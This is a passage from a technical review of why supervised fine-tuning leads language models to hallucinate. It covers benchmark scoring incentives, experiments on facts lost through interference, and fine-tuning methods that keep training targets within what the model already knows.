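| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but the experiment changed how the models answered, not how they were trained. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers choose data and methods to optimise benchmark scores, but their paper doesn't measure how much hallucination this causes. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so developers can sometimes resist the pressure to maximise accuracy.

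*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also holds that scoring contributes to hallucination, but gives it a smaller role because it only amplifies a baseline of errors set by the limits of models and their data. The paper adds that language models used as judges in benchmarks give higher scores to long answers and can mark a fluent falsehood as correct, so even a wrong guess can earn a point.

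*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive argument. It argues that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, always has to produce a next token and has no internal mechanism for withholding an answer, so it cannot prefer guessing to abstaining. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and a model can learn when to produce it. Kang and colleagues' student model learned to do so from examples that paired the phrase with questions it could not answer. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment also abstained more often when the prompt offered more credit for it. However, where the stated penalties for errors were highest, all four scored worse without the safeguard than they would have by always abstaining.

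### What the InstructGPT comparison measured

The argument about scoring explains why hallucination persists, but it doesn't show that SFT is harmless. To show that, sceptics have cited the InstructGPT paper. A reader named eminorhan commented under Goldberg's essay that a chart in the paper contradicts the idea that SFT causes hallucination. In that chart, the SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and the models that OpenAI went on to train with human feedback.

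The chart pools results from models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Another reader, tomatopuree, looked up the results for each size and replied that SFT beat the main feedback-trained version only at 175 billion, and by a small margin. This weakens the comparison between the two kinds of training but doesn't affect the comparison with the base model. The feedback-trained models also started as SFT models, so the chart cannot show how feedback would have worked without SFT.

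The larger problem is that Ouyang and colleagues counted claims absent from a supplied text rather than errors of recall. When the task is to summarise an article, the annotator and the model both have the article, so the target answer need not contain any information the model lacks. Goldberg considered SFT "very effective" for such tasks, and the chart is consistent with this. In one of the project's datasets, summaries and questions about a supplied text made up about 7% of customer prompts, compared with 12% for open questions, the kind that exposes gaps in knowledge.

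The same project also included a test closer to recall, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, which counts against any claim that the whole fine-tuning process makes models less truthful. But pre-training text usually repeats such misconceptions, and training a model to stop repeating them differs from training it to admit that it never learned a person's birthday. The InstructGPT models were also trained with feedback, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

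### Where the views can be combined

In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, a forum commenter listed several causes of its falsehoods in order. Pre-training gives a model a strong tendency to make things up. SFT reinforces this tendency if the training answers contain information the model doesn't know. Reinforcement learning could in theory correct it, but the signal is noisy, and annotators sometimes reward errors they don't notice. The commenter suspected that annotators' mistakes caused only a minority of the problem.

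The commenter added that developers can partly avoid the problem in SFT by matching the answers to what the model seems to know. The commenter called this "a technique that was employed here", apparently meaning in ChatGPT. If so, facts the model didn't know in the SFT answers cannot explain all of ChatGPT's hallucinations. Another participant agreed about the causes and thought that the problem kept getting worse during SFT. Neither offered measurements, so the order of the list of causes is informed opinion.

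Kalai and colleagues' theorem closely fits the argument about guessing. It holds for any source of true text, and they compare its question-and-answer form to distillation. A teacher's correct answers about birthdays that the student never learned are an example of such a source. SFT on them would apply the same pressure to guess as pre-training, with a smaller set of examples and fewer admissions of ignorance. Adding more admissions to the training text does not remove the theorem's lower bound on errors, which is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that randomly placed "I don't know" answers failed to teach selective abstention.

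This account is also compatible with the idea that fine-tuning passes on unwarranted confidence. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the version after reinforcement learning was much less so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the theorem, Vempala (2025) says that later training reduces both hallucination and calibration. Something after pre-training therefore distorts a model's confidence. The cause could be right-or-wrong scoring or fine-tuning targets written by someone who had already seen the answer. Comparing the two GPT-4 versions doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

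This view conflicts with the others only if it makes the stronger claim that changing the targets makes little difference when the base model, prompts and scoring stay the same. Becker and colleagues ran an experiment close to this, and their student model wrote less accurate biographies when the targets included unknown claims. A defender could reply that commercial models go through much more training after SFT, which might erase the difference, but neither the theorem nor the benchmark results test whether it does.

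The strongest evidence against the strong claim is that learning new facts can disrupt old ones. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. But Kalai and colleagues' theorem describes a model fitted to one source of text and has no term for how a second round of training affects facts learned in the first. After long training on Unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuned model missed nearly half of the HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly. Neither a fact missing from pre-training nor a benchmark that rewards guessing can explain that loss.

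## Whether the errors are guesses or lost facts

When a fine-tuned student misses a question that it used to answer correctly, it may have lost the fact, or it may still have the fact but have learned to answer without using it. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened, so Kaplan and colleagues looked for training data on which the possible causes would have different effects. Like Gekhman and colleagues, they counted an error as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

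They compared three explanations for the errors. The guessing account is that SFT teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The capacity account is that a network can store only so many facts, and once it is nearly full, new facts displace old ones. The interference account is that similar names have similar representations, so storing a fact about one name also changes the answers for names like it.

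| Account | New facts about names that resemble known ones | New facts about names that resemble nothing known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | Known facts suffer | Known facts suffer about as much |
| Limited capacity | Known facts suffer more as the number of new facts grows | The same |
| Interference | Known facts suffer more as the number of new facts grows | Known facts hardly suffer, however many new facts there are |

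### Reproducing the loss

Kaplan and colleagues began with real facts of four types: the country a place is in, a country's capital, a creative work's language, and a creative work's country of origin. They used SLiCK to select 8,000 facts that the base model always got right and 8,000 that it never got right. They then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on both sets together and tested it on other facts that it had always got right.

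The student answered 93% of these test questions after one or two passes. As it went on to learn the unknown facts, its score fell by about 15 points to 78%, and the fall levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. A student trained only on the known facts finished at 96%. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training on the unknown facts lowered the score by 11 to 12 points.

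Accuracy fell more on less secure knowledge, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts. On WeaklyKnown facts, however, the student trained only on known facts did worse, answering just 4% or 5% correctly, against about 14% for the student that had also trained on unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on easily recalled facts makes harder ones less accessible, which adds to the case against such training.

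The timing suggests that the new facts cause the errors, but it doesn't show whether the errors are guesses or lost facts, since a habit of guessing might also take several passes through the training data to form.

### Bergadena and the random identifiers

In the deciding experiment, Kaplan and colleagues invented place names by cutting real ones into tokens and recombining them. Bergadena, for example, joins the start of Bergamo to the end of Pasadena. They assigned each invented place a random real country and trained the student to say which country it was in. Other students learned the same kind of fact about random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Every student learned all of its new facts and still answered at least 90% of the known questions in its training set.

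Fine-tuning on a thousand name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out known facts by several points, and fine-tuning on a million lowered it by 39. With identifiers, the loss stayed between 0 and 4 points over the whole range. Changing the answers made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the countries with invented country names or random labels, a million name-like places still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers lowered it by 4.

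They also made in-between names by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the base model's representation of each kind of name matched its representations of real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained a student on 10,000 facts of each kind.

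| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities, last layer | Loss on held-out known facts (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens swapped | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token swapped | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises with similarity at every step, so a peculiarity of the identifiers is unlikely to explain the result. Capacity clearly did not cause these losses, because the identifiers needed as many stored answers as the name-like places. The experiment is a weaker test of whether capacity ever matters. Picking one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such answers take up about a megabyte, and the network has 1.5 billion weights. Unless pre-training had nearly filled the network, neither kind of name would have used up its capacity.

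Kaplan and colleagues also compared the student's representation of each held-out subject, taken at the end of the subject's name and halfway through the network, with the one from before training. During the first pass the representations drifted by about 5% (one minus the cosine similarity) with either kind of name, apparently because the student was learning the question format. The drift stopped there with identifiers but continued to about 11% with name-like places, and in that case the held-out subjects also changed position relative to one another instead of only moving as a group.

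### How one fact disturbs another

To explain why a made-up town should disturb what a model knows about Milan, Kaplan and colleagues treat factual recall as an associative memory, in which all facts share one matrix of weights. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the network, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The memory adds up one term per fact:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top \qquad\qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

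Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for subject $x$, and $s_y(x)$ is the score of answer $y$ for that subject. The model gives the answer with the highest score. If all keys were at right angles, facts would not affect one another. Real keys are not, so each fact also affects the scores for subjects with similar keys.

A step of SFT on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ adds $\eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_j^\top$ to the matrix, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the student's current probabilities. For an old subject $h$, the score of answer $y$ then changes by

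$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

The old subject enters only through the last factor, the overlap between the two keys.

Suppose the student scores Italy 3 points above Greece for Milan. It then takes one step, with $\eta = 1$, on a new place whose target is Greece. Before the step, it gave the new place a 10% chance of being in Greece and a 40% chance of being in Italy. If the answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the step raises the new place's score for Greece by 0.9 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.4. Milan's scores change by the same amounts multiplied by the overlap. The overlaps in the table are invented for illustration.

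| | Bergadena, overlap 0.7 | Loc_fcfb46ee, overlap 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in Greece's score for Milan | +0.63 | +0.045 |
| Change in Italy's score for Milan | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| Italy's remaining lead | 2.09 | 2.94 |
| Identical steps needed to make Milan Greek | 4 | 47 |

A real training set spreads its answers over many countries, so the pushes on Milan partly cancel and leave a random disturbance. In the model, this disturbance grows with $\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with Milan. Ten thousand name-like places with an overlap of 0.7 give $\sqrt{S} = 70$, while a million identifiers with an overlap of 0.05 give 50, so the identifiers can do less harm, as they did in the experiment. The model also implies that a fact is safer when its answer has a large lead over the alternatives, which fits the greater loss of MaybeKnown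 facts.

The measured similarities fit the model less well. If the overlap for identifiers were 0.45, a million of them would give a $\sqrt{S}$ of at least 450, whereas ten thousand name-like places could not exceed 100 even with identical keys. The identifiers should then have done more damage than the places, but they did less. Perhaps the keys the network uses for recall overlap less than the representations that Kaplan and colleagues compared. They offer the model only as a guide to which facts will be damaged more, but with these similarities it predicts even that order incorrectly. The model also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, although the drift measurements show that they move.

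### Blocking new facts or containing them

If learning new facts causes the damage, a developer can stop the student from learning them or limit how far their effects spread. Kaplan and colleagues tried both on the original mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts.

| Training method | New facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
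| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Weight decay | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| LoRA | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Updating only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the student from learning new ones. The student still learned to answer in the right format, though it got 94.6% of the known training questions right instead of 99.0%. This suits a developer who wants to teach a style or a task, but doesn't help one who wants to add knowledge. The choice of layer seems to matter mainly because it affects how many new facts the student learns. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only part of the feed-forward layers, the student learned 24% of the new facts and its accuracy on held-out facts was 88.3%, between the two extremes.

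In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention weights was not enough to prevent forgetting, and that only training a single attention matrix worked. In their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, training all the attention weights did slightly better than training any single matrix. Their claim appears in a discussion of the larger models, so the remedy needs to be checked on those models.

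Self-distillation allows the new facts in. Here the teacher does not see a worked solution or anything else that the student lacks. It is a frozen snapshot of the student, taken after one pass over the known facts, when the student has learned the answer format but none of the unknown facts. Training then continues on the full mixture with an extra term that keeps the student's predictions close to the snapshot's:

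$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{snapshot}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points under standard SFT, and the student learned almost as many new facts.

On an unknown fact the two terms pull in different directions, because the target is Greece and the snapshot prefers something else. Leaving aside a temperature setting that changes the exact figures, the loss is lowest at the average of the two:

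$$p^*(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbf{1}[y = a] + p_{\text{snapshot}}(y)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=a]$ is 1 for the target answer and 0 for any other. If the snapshot gives Greece 10% and Italy 40%, the best student gives Greece 55% and Italy 20%. Greece becomes the top answer, and the pressure stops there instead of driving its probability towards 100%, so less of it reaches Milan. The formula also implies a cost that Kaplan and colleagues do not measure. The student stays only about half sure of what it has just learned, and would often get it wrong if it sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most probable one. The method also takes extra computation, because the snapshot has to process every training batch, and a larger $\lambda$ protects old facts better but makes new ones take much longer to learn.

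The protection depends on a small part of the snapshot's predictions. In a test with 10,000 name-like places, matching only the snapshot's 76 most probable tokens held the loss to about 3 points. Matching 76 random tokens left it at about 10 points, the same as standard SFT. Fine-tuning apparently needs to preserve the ranking of the plausible answers.

The other methods in the table limit changes to the weights. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, LoRA confines changes to small added matrices, and elastic weight consolidation penalises changes most for weights that matter to a sample of known facts. In the associative-memory model, the size of an update is $\eta\,\|u_a - \bar{u}\|\,\|k_j\|$, which doesn't depend on any old subject's key. An update for Bergadena can be as large as one for an identifier, so a penalty on size treats them alike, although only one of them disturbs the fact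 stored about Milan. Making the penalty stronger mostly blocked learning. With a stronger setting, elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy on held-out facts to 86.9%, but the student learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

### The remedies on Alpaca

Kaplan and colleagues then fine-tuned the same base model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, with target answers from a stronger model. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote short questions about facts in the data, and the researchers held some out to test whether the fine-tuned model still knew the answers. Llama 3.3 70B also compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 200 instructions with reference answers. The table gives the share of the fine-tuned model's answers that Llama 3.3 70B preferred after four passes through the training data, counting ties as half, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the factual questions after five passes.

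| | Preferred answers (%) | Held-out facts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Standard SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Both remedies did better than standard SFT on facts, but the test had only 229 factual questions, so self-distillation's advantage amounts to 13 questions. Standard SFT reached 86.9% after three passes, higher than either remedy's final score, before falling to 80.3% after four. Stopping after three would have avoided the drop, but Kaplan and colleagues chose the fourth pass because the model answered instructions best then. Developers who select a model by the quality of its answers could easily miss the drop in factual accuracy.

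After all five passes, the model trained with standard SFT answered six fewer questions correctly than the base model. That loss is small compared with the frequent hallucination Taori and colleagues saw in the original Alpaca, though they trained a different model on more data. If forgetting is generally this mild with ordinary instruction data, most of a fine-tuned model's false claims must be about things it never knew.

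### Whether the test rules out guessing

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main driver of the lost facts and that the identifier results are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural cause. Their argument counts against a habit of guessing regardless of the question, but a student could learn to guess only for some kinds of name. Kang and colleagues found that their students' default answers took over gradually as questions became less familiar. A student trained on identifiers could learn to give an arbitrary country for anything beginning with "Loc_" and recall Milan's country as before. A name like Bergadena has no such prefix, so the habit would spread to real places, and it would spread further the more the training names resembled real ones. The graded series fits selective guessing as well as it fits interference. The drift in the representations of real places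 favours interference, because a habit of guessing would not need to change how the network represents Milan.

The results give less support to explanations that depend on the wording of the question. Ghosal and colleagues proposed that poorly known facts teach a model to attend to the question words and neglect the name, and Dang and colleagues found that damage spread between tasks with similar wording. But when Kaplan and colleagues put identifiers and name-like places into the same question, only the name-like places did much harm. Dang and colleagues' new facts were all about people with realistic names, so wording and similar names may have acted together in their experiments. The loss was also just as large when the attention weights were frozen, which suggests that the loss does not require changes to those weights. This agrees with evidence from Zucchet and colleagues that feed-forward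 layers are the main site of the damage. Attention patterns could still have shifted, since they also depend on the output of the feed-forward layers.

### Whether a lost fact is gone

Interference can stop an answer from being a model's most likely output without erasing it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but lost the ability to interpret them in a prompt only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. The fine-tuning introduced nothing new to learn, so the parallel with learning new facts is only partial.

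In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on new facts about invented people, and tested it throughout on facts it had answered correctly before. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. Recall then recovered as the model learned the new facts, although the training data contained none of the old ones, and later declined slowly. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts fell and did not recover.

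Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a component that all keys share. Early in training, every new fact pushes along this component towards the part of the vocabulary that contains the new answers, which moves all the old facts too. To test this explanation, they subtracted the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, including those that training on real products had suppressed, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The result suggests that most of the lost facts were still stored in the model but had become inaccessible.

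Kaplan and colleagues took their real unknown facts from the same dataset as those products, so some of their 15-point loss may be recoverable too. They acknowledge that interference may disrupt recall without erasing knowledge. The shared push also makes guessing and interference less distinct. It biases the student towards the kind of answer its training favoured, much as blind guessing would, and it reaches old facts because their keys overlap with those of the new facts.

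The type of answer had a larger effect in Palit and colleagues' experiments than in Kaplan and colleagues'. Palit and colleagues trained a small model from scratch and found that new facts caused only a slow decline, not a collapse, when their answers came from the same range as all the old answers. Kaplan and colleagues changed the type of answer and found almost no difference, perhaps because slow, fact-by-fact damage dominates in long training.

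### Measuring both errors in one run

Kaplan and colleagues excluded questions the student never could answer, so their tests cannot show whether fine-tuning makes it invent more answers to them. Kang and colleagues measured that behaviour but did not track the loss of known facts. Zucchet and colleagues observed both problems in one small model, but they saw the unwarranted confidence before fine-tuning and the loss of facts during it.

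A single experiment could measure both errors during the same fine-tuning run. It would need two sets of test questions, chosen before training. One would cover real places whose country the base model always gets right. The other would cover invented places with realistic names that appear in no training set, so any country the student names would be a fabrication. Every training set would include 8,000 known facts, plus 1,000 questions about other invented places with "I don't know" as the target. Without those questions, a student might never abstain, and the researchers could not detect an increase in how often it answers. Each student would also train on 8,000 further examples of one kind, and the researchers would record both errors after every pass through the training data.

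| Further examples | Lost facts, if interference causes them | Fabrications, if the student learns to guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More known facts | Few | Few |
| Name-like places with countries | About 10 points | About 89% of unseen places |
| Identifiers with countries | About 2 points | Few if the habit depends on the kind of name, many if it does not |
| Name-like places with countries, updating attention layers only | Few | Many |

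The 89% comes from the averaging formula, since 8,000 of the 9,000 targets for name-like invented places would be countries. The last row tests the two explanations separately, because a student that updates only its attention layers can hardly memorise new facts but can still learn a way of responding. If this student made up answers freely while keeping its old facts, the habit of guessing would not depend on memorisation. Subtracting the strongest direction from each weight change after training, as Palit and colleagues did, would show how many of the seemingly lost facts the student still held.

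## Whether keeping targets within the student's knowledge reduces false claims

If SFT causes hallucination by training the student to state facts it doesn't know, then removing those facts from the targets should reduce hallucination. Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning applies this idea by filtering or rewriting the targets so that they contain only what the base model already knows. The versions researchers have tried differ mainly in how they determine what the student knows.

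### How much of the data the student does not know

On the test that Becker and colleagues used, Qwen3-4B-Base could recall 79.4% of the claims in the OASST1 answers that call for stored knowledge, and OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, could recall 80.7%. Qwen could recall every claim in about a third of the answers. The share of unknown claims, about a fifth for both models, is much smaller than in most of the forgetting experiments, where half or more of the training facts were often unknown.

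The share of claims counted as known depends heavily on the pass mark. It rose to 84.7% when Becker and colleagues stopped counting contradictions against a claim, and fell to 53.6% when they required three questions on which both sampled answers confirmed the claim.

No comparable figure seems to exist for answers written by a stronger model. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) extracted about 3.3 million facts from 265,568 answers by DeepSeek-V3, a large model, but did not report how many of those facts its students knew. Two other studies each trained the same student on answers from different sources, which allows the sources to be compared. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used Meta's Llama 2, and *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3. The table gives the average number of correct and false facts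 in the biographies that each student wrote. The Llama 3 figures are calculated from published scores and fact counts, and only rows for the same student are comparable.

| Student | Author of the targets | Correct facts | False facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | The base model | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | The base model with retrieved documents | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | Volunteers (OASST1) | 21.1 | 26.8 |
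| Llama 2 70B | The base model for factual prompts, volunteers for the rest | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | text-davinci-003 (Alpaca) | about 7 | about 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 (Alpaca's instructions) | about 13 | about 19 |

The first pair is the cleanest comparison because the same model wrote both sets of biographies, one with documents to consult and one without. The biographies written with documents were more accurate, at 55% correct against 39%, but the student trained on them produced two more false facts per biography than the student trained on the other set, and no more true ones. The effect is small, and the test covered only 183 people.

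About 42% of the student's claims were correct whether it was trained on answers from GPT-4 or from the older teacher. Training on GPT-4's answers made the student write nearly twice as much, so it made nearly twice as many false claims. None of these experiments compares human-written answers with a stronger model's answers to the same prompts.

### Letting the base model write the targets

FLAME doesn't need to measure what the base model knows. In its supervised stage, the base model writes its own answers, on the assumption that it will mostly write what it knows.

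1. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 3,200 OASST1 prompts with human answers, then asked it which of the prompts call for facts. "Give me a brief history of coffee" does, and a request for a story about a pig on the moon does not.
2. For each factual prompt, they found the five most similar prompts in the data and showed the base model those prompts with their human answers, so that it could see what a good answer looks like.
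3. The base model then wrote ten answers to the factual prompt, and these replaced the human one. Prompts that did not call for facts kept their human answers.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the combined set.

With Llama 2 70B, the FActScore for biographies rose from 44.7 to 49.5. The untuned base model, shown five sample biographies, scored 53.1, so the method recovered about half of the drop caused by ordinary SFT. On a set of factual prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the score rose from 38.6 to 41.4, and on a third set it stayed about the same. A judge model rated the student's general answers about as highly as those of the student trained only on human answers.

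Targets that the base model writes itself include its guesses, though they contain no facts from a better-informed author. Training on them still shows the student a confident answer to every factual prompt, including those it cannot answer.

### Removing what looks unfamiliar

The alternative is to start from the better author's answer and take things out. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, do this with a method called UNIT-cut, which uses the base model's token probabilities to judge each claim. Raw probabilities are misleading, because a model may be unsure how a sentence will be worded and quite sure of the fact. UNIT-cut tries to separate the two. At each token of a claim, it takes the base model's most probable alternatives, and a second model sorts them into those that keep the meaning ($M$),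 those that contradict it ($C$) and those that do neither. The score for token $x$ is

$$c(x) = \frac{\sum_{v \in M} p(v)}{\sum_{v \in M \cup C} p(v)}$$

and the uncertainty of the whole claim is 1 minus the product of its tokens' scores. Suppose a target says that Paris has 2 million inhabitants. If the base model gives "2" a probability of 0.2, "two" 0.1, "3" 0.3 and "many" 0.4, the score is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. "Many" drops out because it neither repeats nor contradicts the figure.

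UNIT-cut removes the most uncertain quarter of all the claims in the dataset, and a language model rewrites each answer from its remaining claims. If an answer has no claims left, the new target is an apology. Because the fraction is fixed, UNIT-cut removes a quarter of the claims whether the student knows nearly all of them or hardly any.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two students and several mixtures of human-written data, and the share of true claims rose in all 32 comparisons. On biographies, it rose from 50% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on LFRQA, a set of detailed answers on subjects such as medicine and finance, and from 50% to 54% for the larger Qwen2.5 14B. A judge told to ignore accuracy found the answers less informative in 21 of the 32 comparisons. All the students trained for only three passes, so the unfamiliar claims did harm even in training well within the length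 that Gekhman and colleagues had found safe.

Si and colleagues tested their method, NOVA, which removes whole examples instead of claims, on data written by teachers. The base model writes several answers to each prompt. NOVA measures how closely the answers' internal representations agree and what share of the answers mean the same as the target. Two texts count as equivalent only if each implies the other. Examples rank higher when the answers agree with one another and with the target. NOVA averages this ranking with one from a model trained to judge quality, and keeps the top 5%, 10% or 15%.

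Llama 3 8B's FActScore rose from 41.9 to 50.5 when it was trained on the top 5% of the GPT-4 data. The student answered every request and wrote slightly more facts per biography than before, so neither refusals nor shorter answers explain the gain. The smaller training set may explain part of it, since students trained on the 5% chosen by three filters that ignore familiarity also improved, scoring between 46.7 and 47.2. When Si and colleagues ranked the data by quality alone, the student scored 43.7. Ranking by familiarity alone gave 55.6, which is good evidence that familiarity matters.

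However, selecting targets by familiarity alone lowered the student's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 64.6 to 48.6. Two long answers rarely imply each other in every detail, so the familiarity test probably favours short and simple targets. Discarding the least familiar data can also remove MaybeKnown facts, which made the best training set in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

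### Keeping the facts and changing how the student learns them

PRISM leaves every target intact but discourages the student from becoming too sure of doubtful facts. It splits each answer into facts and gives each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1, which is high when the sentence has weak support. A sentence that relies on a riskier one inherits its risk. PRISM then adds a second term to the usual loss for a target token with probability $p$:

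$$-\log p \;-\; \lambda\, r \log(1-p)$$

Here $r$ is the risk and $\lambda$ sets the strength, with 0.1 working best. If we ignore how PRISM averages the two terms over tokens, the loss is lowest at $p = 1/(1+\lambda r)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a risk of 0.5, that is about 95%, whereas ordinary SFT would keep pushing $p$ towards 100%.

The extra penalty term applies only if the target token is already the student's first choice and would remain so after its probability was multiplied by $1-r$. Suppose the student gives the target 90% and the runner-up 5%. At a risk of 0.5, the target would drop to 45% and the runner-up would rise to about 28%, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.8, the runner-up would overtake the target, so the penalty does not apply. A fact with a risk of 1 never receives the penalty under this formula, so the penalty misses the least supported claims.

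The average score on three factual tests rose by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. These results provide little evidence about the knowledge gap, because the risk scores measure how well a claim is supported, not whether the student knows it, and the two question-answering tests gave the student five retrieved passages to answer from. Xu and colleagues also ran a version of NOVA on their DeepSeek answers. It beat ordinary SFT on both Qwen models but lowered Llama's average from 71.5 to 67.2, so NOVA may not help with every student and dataset.

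Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, close the gap between the targets and the student's knowledge by teaching the student the facts before training it to use them. Their method uses LoRA, whose small added matrices can be detached after training.

1. They break the target biographies into single statements, such as that a certain John Estes was born in 1987, and paraphrase each one several times.
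2. They train one LoRA on these statements. With it attached, the student knows the facts in the targets.
3. They freeze that LoRA, add a second one and train only the second on the biographies. It should learn how to turn stored facts into a biography, since the facts are already there.
4. They detach the first LoRA and keep the second, which now has to draw on what the base model knew originally.

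In a stronger version of this method, several knowledge LoRAs hold different facts about the same fictitious person. One might contain only a birth year and another only a birthplace, and the target biography changes to match whichever is attached. The second LoRA, which is trained on these biographies, cannot lower its loss by memorising one of them, so it has to learn to state whatever facts the attached knowledge LoRA contains. The person must be fictitious because detaching a knowledge LoRA would not remove facts about a real person that the base model already held.

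Liu and colleagues report that the method reduced hallucination more than existing methods did on biographies, medical answers and short questions. It should also limit how much learning new facts damages the student's existing knowledge, because the changes that stored the new facts are removed before the student is used. Removing them is the unusual step, since training doesn't guarantee that a skill learned with one store of knowledge will work with another.

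### Asking the base model about every claim

Becker and colleagues suspected that FLAME relies too heavily on the base model and that UNIT-cut's probabilities are a poor measure of what the model knows. They designed a replacement for each.

Like FLAME, Evidence Rewrite starts from an answer that the base model writes. The base model first expands this answer, because some claims will be removed later. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then splits the answer into claims, checks each one against Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the supported ones. The new answer contains only true claims that the base model produced.

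Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and keeps only the claims that pass the test used to measure the gap. The test uses five questions per claim and two answers per question. A claim passes if at least two questions have a confirming answer and at most two have a contradicting one, a threshold written as 2/1/2/1. The OASST1 answer about dark matter is an example.

1. GPT-5 mini splits the volunteer's two sentences into claims. Eight need stored knowledge, including that dark matter does not interact with the electromagnetic field and that it makes up about 85% of matter.
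2. GPT-5 mini compares Qwen3-4B-Base's ten answers about each claim with the claim itself. For seven of the claims, at least eight of the ten answers agree. Eight agreeing answers must come from at least four different questions, and the other two can contradict the claim on two questions at most, so all seven pass.
3. For the 85% claim, all ten answers say 27%. No question receives a confirming answer and all five receive a contradicting one, so the claim fails both halves of the rule.
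4. GPT-5 mini deletes the second sentence and leaves the first unchanged. The new target says what dark matter is and no longer says how much there is.

If too little of an answer remains, the target becomes "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." This happened to the answer about the "Dear Prudence" lyric, whose only remaining claim was that the song is by the Beatles. Of the 3,467 targets, 302 became refusals. Most of the others changed little, and the median answer kept 97% of its characters.

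### The methods side by side

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on OASST1 with each approach, using the same training settings, and asked every student for biographies of the same 500 people. The numbers of false claims in the table are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Targets | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims | Supported share (%) | FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
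| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0 | 34.1 |
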